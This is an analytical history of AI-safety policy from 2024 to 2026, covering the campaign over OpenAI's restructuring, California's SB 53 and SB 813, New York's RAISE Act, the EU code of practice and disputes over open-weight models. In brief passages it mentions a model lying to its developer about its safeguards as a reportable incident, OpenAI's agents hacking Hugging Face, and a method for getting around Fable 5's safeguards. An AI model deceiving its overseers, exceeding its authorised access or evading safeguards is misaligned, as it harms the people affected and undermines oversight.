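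By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). So the nonprofit set up a company that could take investors' money, kept control of it, and capped what investors could earn. With a cap of 100 times the investment, a $10 million stake that earned $3 billion would give the investor $1 billion and the nonprofit $2 billion. An ordinary start-up would hardly ever reach such a cap, but OpenAI's leaders thought AGI might make theirs the most valuable company in history. The company's operating agreement also put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

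The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but almost all the employees supported him, and he returned within days. Investors then reportedly pressed for a more conventional structure. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that a public benefit corporation would take over the business. This is a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit would own shares in the new company and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

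Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Members of the public generally can't sue to enforce a charity's purpose, so opponents of the restructuring had to persuade these officials or support a plaintiff with his own claim. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, before Hinton spoke publicly in the campaigns that followed.

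### Encode's brief

The first opportunity came when Musk sued OpenAI, which he had left before founding a competitor, xAI. He asked a federal court in Oakland for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the restructuring until a trial. On 27 December 2024 Encode, the youth group that had co-sponsored SB 1047, asked to file a friend-of-the-court brief. Its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supported only the part of Musk's request that dealt with the restructuring.

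A judge considering an injunction may take the public interest into account, and Encode argued that the restructuring would remove a legal protection for the public. The nonprofit's directors had to put safe and beneficial AGI first, whereas the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance the public benefit against stockholders' financial interests and owe the public no duty that it can enforce. As an example, Encode cited the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Encode questioned whether a company that had to seek a return for its investors could legally do that.

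Hinton did not sign the brief, but he contributed a statement to Encode's (2024) press release. He said that OpenAI had made safety promises and received tax benefits as a nonprofit, and that letting it "tear all of that up when it becomes inconvenient" would send a very bad message to others in the field. This argument doesn't depend on how soon AGI arrives, so someone who shares LeCun's doubts about language models could still agree with it.

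The connection with Musk was a liability. Gizmodo described the filing as support for Musk's lawsuit, which was accurate about its legal effect but implied a closer alliance than Encode's limited support for his motion warranted. In March 2025 the judge accepted Encode's brief but denied the injunction.

### The case in *Not for Private Gain*

On 17 April 2025 a group of campaigners acted outside Musk's lawsuit, writing to Jennings and to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The letter's main authors were Page Hedley, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, Sunny Gandhi of Encode, and Tyler Whitmer, who had been Encode's lawyer on the December brief, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*. The group published the letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025), six days later. Hinton signed it, as did Lawrence Lessig and Stuart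 Russell, who had signed the SB 1047 letter with him. Other signatories included the Nobel economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and ten people who had worked at OpenAI.

The signatories based their legal argument on OpenAI's stated purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. Under a Delaware precedent, *Oberly v. Kirby*, a charity's directors have a special duty to advance its purpose, and an action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to that purpose is beyond the corporation's powers. The signatories then cited OpenAI's leaders on the value of nonprofit control, including Altman, who told Congress in 2023 that the unusual structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission. If he was right, they argued, giving up nonprofit control would threaten OpenAI's purpose, so the directors had no power to do it.

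They also argued that no sale price could make up for the loss, because money could no longer buy as much influence over AGI as the nonprofit already had. They compared the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other charitable work. Their demand was stricter than that of many other critics, who mainly wanted the nonprofit to receive a fair price.

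The signatories listed six safeguards at risk. They were certain that the plan would end the priority of the mission over profit and the leaders' enforceable duty to the public. They also expected it to end the profit caps and the nonprofit's ownership of any AGI that OpenAI built. OpenAI had not said what would happen to its commitment to a majority of independent directors or its promise to help a safety-conscious competitor.

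The signatories' argument is weak on how well nonprofit control had worked. They complained of rushed safety tests and a broken promise to give 20% of OpenAI's computing power to a safety team, but all of this had happened under the structure they wanted to keep. They answered in a note that if OpenAI broke an enforceable commitment, the state should enforce it rather than let OpenAI drop it. That is a good answer only if the attorneys general are willing to intervene. The signatories evidently had doubts about the board too, since they asked for the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of its decision and for a majority with no personal interest in the company.

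Hinton added that he wanted OpenAI to carry out its mission "instead of enriching their investors". He also said he was happy that there was now an effort "that does not involve Elon Musk".

### The report that Bengio signed

On the day the letter appeared, SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI staff and AI experts ask Attorneys General to block for-profit* (2025) reported that Hinton had joined forces with Bengio and Russell. Bengio is not on the published list of signatories.

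The SiliconANGLE reporter evidently confused the April letter with *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of AI companies published in June 2024, and which Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed. The reporter counts 11 OpenAI staff among the signatories, including four anonymous current employees, and also names Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda. These details all match the earlier letter rather than the April list. The reporter also attributes a sentence from the earlier letter to the April one.

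The signatories of the 2024 letter asked AI companies to let employees warn the public about risks. The letter did not mention OpenAI's restructuring, but it said that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not enough to ensure effective oversight of AI companies. Hinton could endorse that and still defend OpenAI's structure, since an insufficient safeguard may be better than none. But his endorsement suggests that he did not see nonprofit control as a substitute for regulation.

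Encode's December press release quotes Hinton and Russell but not Bengio. Encode's announcement of the August 2025 letter does not list him among the notable signatories either, although the group had every reason to mention a Turing laureate (Encode, 2025). He therefore played at most a small part in the organised campaign. He and Hinton had acted together on SB 1047, but the campaigners against the restructuring could use only Hinton's name.

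### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI had already dismissed similar objections when 12 former employees asked to file their own brief in Musk's case. The company answered that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that it was adopting the same structure as Anthropic and xAI, Fortune (2025) reported. This did not address the critics' fear that the nonprofit would survive but lose control of the company. The comparison with Anthropic was fairer, but Anthropic had not begun as a charity.

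The company gave a fuller defence on 15 May in a letter to Bonta, which responded to a petition that a coalition of California nonprofits had filed on 9 April, not to the letter Hinton had signed. OpenAI's lawyers argued that less public-spirited organizations would control AGI if the company couldn't raise enough money. They wrote that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google $75 billion, and that many potential investors had declined to invest because of OpenAI's structure. The need for capital is the best argument for the restructuring, because a nonprofit that controls a company far behind its competitors has little influence over AGI. Hedley and the other signatories had anticipated this argument in April, writing that OpenAI had never explained why simplifying investors' shares required it to end the nonprofit's control.

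The lawyers also attacked the critics' motives. They wrote that OpenAI's most powerful detractors, including Musk, stood to "massively profit if OpenAI falters", and that the petition's legal positions echoed those of competitors. There was some basis for this, since Musk was a competitor and Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, also opposed the conversion. Encode's brief would also have helped Musk if it had persuaded the judge.

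But the critics had good evidence of their independence. Encode told the court that nobody else had paid for its brief. According to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, the organisers of *Not for Private Gain* said they had taken no money from OpenAI's competitors and that none of the signatories worked for one. Hinton had left Google, a competitor, two years earlier and had publicly distanced himself from Musk. Bonta's office also treated Musk differently from the other critics. In April it refused to let him sue in the state's name, citing his personal and financial interests. Even if OpenAI had been right about the critics' motives, they could still have been right about charity law.

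### The reversal in May and the August letter

By the time OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Bonta, the company had dropped the most disputed part of its plan. OpenAI (2025) announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would keep control of the new public benefit corporation. The company still planned to abolish the profit caps. Altman said the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors.

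The nonprofit would be able to appoint and dismiss the new company's directors, but those directors would have to weigh shareholders' interests, which the old company could put second. The organisers of the April letter concluded that OpenAI had abandoned one of their six safeguards, the profit caps, and that the other five were still at risk. They suggested writing the priority of the mission into the new company's certificate of incorporation. SoftBank had committed $30 billion and could take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed, yet its finance chief said that from its perspective "nothing has really changed", Obsolete reports. The remark supports the critics because it suggests both that investors could accept nonprofit control and that the control OpenAI had kept might not constrain it much.

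On 4 August the same organisers published an open letter with the California coalition and a watchdog group, the Midas Project. Its more than 100 signatories included Hinton, Lessig, Russell and Audrey Tang, who had also signed Mozilla's defence of openness in 2023.

The August letter was much less demanding than the one in April. Its signatories wanted "at least a basic level of transparency", as quoted in Futurism's *Demand and Deliver*. They put seven questions to OpenAI, including whether the company would still have a legal duty to put its mission first, what would happen to the profit caps, and whether the nonprofit's directors had financial conflicts of interest. This was a sensible change of approach, because once OpenAI had conceded nonprofit control in principle, the dispute moved to the wording of documents that the public had not seen.

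### The October terms

California signed an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object to the restructuring. The table compares the six safeguards in the April letter with the outcome.

| Safeguard | December 2024 plan, according to the April letter | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Lost | Kept for safety and security decisions only |
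| Leaders have an enforceable duty to the public | Lost | Kept for the nonprofit's directors, but not the company's |
| Capped returns for investors | Reportedly lost | Lost |
| Majority of independent directors | Unknown | Kept, but the company's board decides who is independent |
| Nonprofit owns any AGI | Lost by default | Not promised, but the nonprofit has access to the technology |
| Help for a safety-conscious competitor | Unknown | Still in the charter, which the company promises to follow |

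The nonprofit also kept control, which was the signatories' main demand. It owns about 26% of the company and Microsoft 27%, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. But the nonprofit's control does not depend on the size of its stake, because it holds a special class of shares that lets it alone appoint the company's directors. The nonprofit could give up those shares. The agreement published by the California Department of Justice (2025) entitles the attorney general to 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or of the company's mission. It does not give the attorney general a veto, but the state keeps its existing powers and could go to court.

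The strongest terms concern safety. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On other decisions, such as how much to charge hospitals for a model, they must take shareholders into account. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. For example, if the committee thought a new model might help someone make a biological weapon, it could stop the release however much money the company would lose. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board.

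Whether the committee uses its power depends on people within OpenAI. Most of the nonprofit's directors can also sit on the company's board, because the agreements require only Kolter and one other director to stay off it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman in 2023 is a counterexample, but its quick reversal supports Weissman's wider point.

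The agreements also set no minimum for safety research, such as the 30% of computing power that Hinton wanted. They bind only OpenAI, whereas SB 1047 would have applied to every developer of a large enough model. Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI had no founding charity whose purpose an attorney general could enforce in the same way.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk continued his case, seeking hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) quoted his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, as saying the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal". The word "hastily" was unfair to Jennings, whose review had lasted more than a year.

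After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose (Fortune, 2026), so the verdict neither confirms nor refutes the legal argument that Hinton and the other signatories had made to the attorneys general.

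Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The verdict left OpenAI's October 2025 structure in place while the company prepared to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The nonprofit's deadline to have a second director who was not on the company's board passed in October 2026.

### Who changed OpenAI's plan

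The attorneys general deserve most of the credit. They could challenge the restructuring in court, and OpenAI negotiated the final terms with them. The Delaware Department of Justice said the reversal in May followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Jennings had an interest in saying so, but OpenAI also credited discussions with both offices. The April letter cannot have started her review, which was already more than six months old.

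OpenAI announced its reversal 18 days after the campaigners sent that letter, and said it had listened to "civic leaders". It may not have meant the campaigners, because in its reply to Bonta ten days later, its lawyers used that phrase for the California nonprofits behind the separate petition. The April letter and the petition probably made it politically harder for two elected attorneys general to approve the original plan, though nobody can say how much each contributed.

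The campaign's influence on the final terms is easier to see. In May *Not for Private Gain* proposed a guarantee in the company's certificate of incorporation that the mission would come first. In October OpenAI accepted such a guarantee for safety and security. Jennings says she had sought to protect the safety mission's priority from the beginning, so the campaigners may not have given her the idea. But they did at least propose a specific legal remedy to officials who were negotiating over the same problem.

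Musk's suit won him nothing in court, but it helped the other critics by making internal documents public. The April letter quotes one of them, a 2015 email in which Altman proposed that the technology should belong "to the world via some sort of nonprofit". The threat of a trial may also have made OpenAI more willing to settle with the states. But Musk's involvement made it easy for OpenAI to question its critics' motives, which was why Hinton welcomed a campaign without him.

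Hinton mainly drew attention to the campaign. Neither the California agreement nor Jennings's announcement mentions him, and the legal argument came from the lawyers who wrote the April letter. But his support made it harder to portray the campaign as a commercial attack by OpenAI's competitors.

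## 2025 and 2026: the state and European rules that followed

Newsom's veto left California without a law on frontier AI, but most of SB 1047's requirements reappeared within two years, usually in a milder form. California, New York and Illinois passed laws on safety plans, incident reports and audits, and European officials finished a code of practice that Bengio helped write. Hinton and Bengio endorsed several state bills, including one that would have shielded AI companies from lawsuits. LeCun took little visible part in these efforts.

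### The advisers' report

The advisers Newsom had named on the day of the veto, Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. They recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and outsiders can check those disclosures. They also advised legislators to combine compute thresholds with other measures, but did not endorse any bill.

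Li and Chayes had opposed SB 1047, so their findings on catastrophic risk were hard to dismiss as the work of the bill's supporters. Sen. Scott Wiener's office reported in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that the two found the evidence linking AI models to biological and other weapons of mass destruction had grown in the three months between their draft and final reports. In the draft, they wrote that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict the harm it would do. Bengio had used the same reasoning when he asked legislators to act before a disaster.

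TechCrunch reported that Bengio had reviewed the draft, as had Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who opposed SB 1047. Hinton and LeCun had no known role.

### SB 53

Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, on the report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. These incidents include some cases of deception by a model, such as lying to its developer about how well its safeguards work, if the lie materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The law protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties (Governor of California, 2025).

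SB 1047 would have forbidden the release of a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, but SB 53 does not forbid releasing a dangerous model. A company with a weak plan complies with SB 53 as long as it follows the plan, so the main pressure to write a better one comes from public criticism. European law requires similar disclosures, but companies make them privately to a regulator. Wiener's office argued that California's disclosures would be less detailed but would hold companies publicly accountable.

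The bill also lost a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, says lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill.

SB 53's lighter duties and the support of Newsom's own advisers are better explanations for why he signed it than his objections to SB 1047. He had complained that the earlier bill regulated models by size, regardless of where people used them. SB 53 has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less from most duties, and also applies regardless of where people use the models.

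While SB 53 awaited Newsom's decision, Wiener's office published praise for the bill from researchers and founders, including Stuart Russell, who repeated the comparison with sandwich shops from the professors' 2024 letter. The office did not include Hinton or Bengio, whose names had appeared repeatedly in press releases for SB 1047. It instead cited Li, the "godmother of AI", as a leader of the group whose recommendations the bill followed. Wiener no longer needed Hinton and Bengio to show that his bill had a scientific basis, since Newsom had chosen the scientists himself. LeCun does not seem to have campaigned against SB 53.

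### New York's RAISE Act

TechCrunch reported that Hinton and Bengio had championed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. LeCun's view of it is not on record. The June text was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, and it prohibited them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

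Governor Kathy Hochul waited almost until her deadline and then proposed to replace nearly the whole text with California's. Legislators resisted, and she signed the bill on 19 December on condition that they pass agreed amendments. The amendments removed the ban on deploying dangerous models, cut the maximum penalties by 90% and adopted California's revenue threshold. Legislators kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a requirement that companies describe their precautions "in detail". They also won a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

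The ban that Hochul removed was the part of the bill closest to Bengio's 2023 proposal for tests before release. The bill he and Hinton had endorsed was therefore much stronger than New York's final law.

Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires major frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The auditors can see whatever they reasonably need, and the companies must publish summaries of their findings. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which suggests that frontier companies found other parts of SB 1047 harder to accept than annual audits. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a Washington think tank usually sceptical of regulation, calls mandatory transparency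 "the right starting point" for such fast-changing technology.

### What survived of SB 1047

The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue |
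| Main duties | Write and follow a safety protocol, test, take reasonable care, be able to shut the model down | Publish and follow a safety plan, publish a report on each new model | As in SB 53, with precautions described in detail |
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk remains | No ban | No ban |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, sooner if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger |
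| Liability for harm | Attorney general can seek damages | None added | No new right for victims to sue |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Open weights | Release allowed with reasonable care; no duty to shut down others' copies | No exemption and no limit on release | No exemption and no limit on release |

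The earlier example of company A shows the difference. A spends $275 million on computing to train a model and publishes the weights, and a criminal uses a fine-tuned copy to do $700 million of damage to California's power grid. SB 1047 counted damage of $500 million or more as a critical harm, so the attorney general could have sought damages if A had neglected its duties and its model had materially enabled the attack. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, so this attack would not qualify if it hurt nobody. Even if the damage reached $1.2 billion, SB 53 would add only a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and nothing if A had followed its published plan. The victims could still sue under ordinary negligence law.

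These laws removed most of the legal risk to developers of open models that LeCun and his allies had complained about in 2024. A company no longer has to persuade a court that it was reasonable to publish weights whose safeguards anyone can remove. A university or research coalition with a budget of $20 million has few or no obligations under them. But the laws do little about the danger Hinton described, because a company can report that its model might help someone build a weapon and then publish the weights anyway, if its own plan allows this.

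SB 53 is also less flexible than SB 1047, which would have let a state agency change the compute thresholds each year from 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to amend the law to cover a dangerous model trained with compute below the threshold.

### SB 813 and the liability shield

On 17 April 2025 Hinton and Bengio endorsed a very different California bill, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813. Fathom (2025), the nonprofit sponsoring the bill, published their letter, which had 21 signatories. Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell, the other two professors who had written to Newsom in support of SB 1047, also signed, but LeCun did not. The signatories called SB 813 "the most responsive, well-designed model yet". They stressed that it was entirely voluntary and that participating companies would receive "certain legal protections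 under state law".

That phrase greatly understated what the bill then offered. The attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a product was certified when it injured someone or damaged property, its developer would have a complete defence against a lawsuit unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "near total immunity" and gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer.

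The committee also warned that certifiers would compete for customers by lowering their standards. Fathom hoped to become a certifier. The committee thought SB 1047 would have set a minimum for safety, while SB 813 set a maximum, because a certified company would have little financial reason to do more than the certificate required. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California both opposed the bill. The Chamber found its standards vague, and the attorneys objected to taking away victims' rights.

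This endorsement is hard to reconcile with what the two laureates had said before. In 2023 both had wanted developers to be legally accountable for harms they could foresee and prevent, and in 2024 Hinton had asked for a law with strong enforcement. The best defence of their position is that a lawsuit is of little use after a catastrophe, and that SB 813 would have rewarded companies for precautions no law then required. Certifiers would have had to plan for biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own. But a reckless company could have declined to take part, and the shield would also have covered everyday injuries unrelated to catastrophe.

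McNerney soon agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. By July 2026 the bill no longer contained that presumption and proposed a state commission to set standards for auditors. The legislature then dropped the commission. Newsom approved the final version on 9 September 2026, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* confirms the signing and describes the law as a voluntary framework.

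The law gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations can qualify as "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. These organisations may charge the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. No company has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit as evidence, but the audit doesn't settle the case. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a registry of AI auditors by 2029 and will bar unregistered people from auditing compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them.

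Hinton and Bengio's letter is therefore evidence that they supported independent assessment, but not that they supported the law Newsom signed. The idea of accredited outside assessors survived without the legal reward meant to attract companies to them.

### Changes for open-source developers

Developers of open software had more success in a California dispute that did not concern frontier AI. A 2025 law required operating system providers to ask for users' ages at account setup and to pass an age range to applications. Apple and Microsoft can do this because they run the accounts. Volunteers who maintain a version of Linux, a free operating system, may not run any accounts, and the law also seemed to hold people responsible even if they had only contributed code.

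*Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes how open-source organisations, developers and users explained these problems to legislators, who revised the rules. The revised text covers complete consumer products rather than their components. It also exempts anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach.

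Slater concludes that a developer's duties should depend on what it knows and controls. SB 1047's shutdown duty had followed this principle by excluding copies outside the developer's control. The principle works less well for the decision to release a model, which the developer controls completely. It also favours groups with the resources to take part in lawmaking. Slater warns that winning such changes to legislation takes legal and technical expertise that many open-source projects lack, and volunteer projects can't count on a Turing laureate to speak for them.

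### Attempts to stop the states

While state legislators were writing these bills, Republicans in Congress tried to block them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The Senate tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, then struck it out on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. State attorneys general and governors from both parties had objected, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's law against cloning musicians' voices. Senators clearly defended the states' right to regulate AI, but their vote is little evidence of how they viewed safety rules for frontier models.

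Hinton and Bengio supported the RAISE Act, which the House version of the moratorium would have prevented New York from enforcing. This put them at odds with the moratorium, though neither led the opposition to it. LeCun does not seem to have taken a public position. His usual argument would not have justified the moratorium, which would also have blocked many state rules on uses of AI, such as automated decisions about jobs and loans. But he had a reason to prefer a single national law, since he had asked the Senate in 2023 for rules that were consistent even across countries.

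On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with onerous laws. The department set up a task force to bring these challenges in January 2026. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so the administration needed either a court ruling or an act of Congress. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois and California passed their audit laws the following year. None of the three laureates was prominent in the dispute over the order.

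### Europe's code of practice

Bengio had a more direct role in Europe. The EU's AI Act sets general duties for makers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission asked independent experts to turn these into a detailed code of practice. Bengio chaired the working group on technical measures against systemic risks. He had earlier asked the US Senate for safety rules without specifying a threshold or a test, but the code needed rules specific enough for a company's engineers to follow. Other experts chaired the remaining groups, and about 1,000 companies, academics and campaigners commented on the drafts, so he was not solely responsible for the text.

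The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter covers models that the act treats as posing systemic risk. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model is above the act's compute threshold for this category but well below the thresholds in California and New York. Developers who sign the chapter agree to assess the dangers of weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and to bring in outside evaluators in most cases. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that declines must show in some other way that it meets the act's binding duties.

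The code's drafters made some allowance for open weights. Developers promise to protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish them, and the promise doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public. The second limit is a form of the marginal-risk test, since a thief would gain little new from such a model. Developers are still expected to judge the risk acceptable before release, which is difficult if anyone can later remove the safeguards.

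Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on 18 July that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, as did Mistral, the French developer of open-weight models. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Mistral's signature is good evidence that a company can publish weights and accept the code, though as a French company it had more reason than Meta to stay on good terms with European regulators.

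LeCun still worked for Meta at the time but does not appear to have commented on the code. At Davos six months earlier, he had accused governments of effectively outlawing open-source AI. The code did not do that, but its risk assessments were the kind of duty on model developers he had long opposed. Hinton had no known part in the code.

### California returns to the shutdown switch

In 2026 California began to reconsider the stronger measures Newsom had rejected. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a version of the "kill switch" in the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

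Anthropic also changed its position, having objected in 2024 to letting the attorney general seek a court order against a release. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company told Newsom the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk. The companies' change of mind supports Hinton and Bengio's argument that voluntary precautions were not enough. It also fits LeCun's old suspicion that companies with closed models favour rules they can meet more easily than open developers can.

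The agencies' recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, go further than SB 1047. The state would set minimum safety standards instead of letting companies write their own plans, and would require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026)). SB 1047 would have required companies to be able to shut down their models, but the attorney general would have needed a judge's order to force a shutdown.

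These were still proposals in early December, and Newsom was about to leave office. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). A shutdown order would work on models that run on a company's own servers but not on copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, so a state that wanted the same control over open models would have to act before their release.

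## 2026: the fight over restricting open-weight models

When California debated SB 1047 in 2024, the best-known open-weight models were American. By the summer of 2026 the strongest were Chinese, and officials in Washington were discussing whether to keep American companies from using them. Nvidia organised the main campaign against restrictions. LeCun attacked restrictions in speeches and posts, blaming first the US government and later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

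### The June access order

The US government acted first against closed models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no practical way to separate users of a shared online service by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Next Web calls the order the first export control on specific AI models rather than on chips.

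Officials seem to have been worried about hacking. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details, but that it understood someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had watched a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, known software flaws, and said that other public models could find them too. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law.

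Both sides could cite the order, although it did not mention open weights. Anthropic withdrew two models within about a day, which would have been impossible if their weights had been published. But its customers lost a tool overnight, which LeCun had warned could happen.

LeCun responded within a week at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. He compared the order to banning the printing press and said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no" (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*). He was siding with Anthropic's customers and criticising limits on access to a closed American model, not a ban on open weights. He also called keeping American models closed a fundamental flaw and praised Chinese developers for publishing their weights.

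In his keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week later that month, LeCun warned that democracy and cultural diversity would be in danger if people came to depend on closed systems from a handful of American and Chinese companies, Vaughan-Nichols reported. He also predicted that an open model built by many countries could surpass the proprietary ones, though Project Tapestry, his own plan for such a model, had barely begun.

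Lambert and Xu wrote on 19 June that they feared the government might restrict open-source AI next, deliberately or by accident. This was then a guess based on the access order and other signs of a new willingness to regulate.

### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Their fear became more plausible on 16 July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion weights and scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than its competitors, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. At two bytes per weight, it would take up 5.6 terabytes, so most users would have to rent computers to run it. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) estimated that China trailed the United States by a few months, down from as much as five years.

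British and American government testers reported on 23 July, however, that K3 performed significantly below other frontier models at hacking, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The case for restricting it therefore depended more on trade and alleged theft than on what criminals could do with it.

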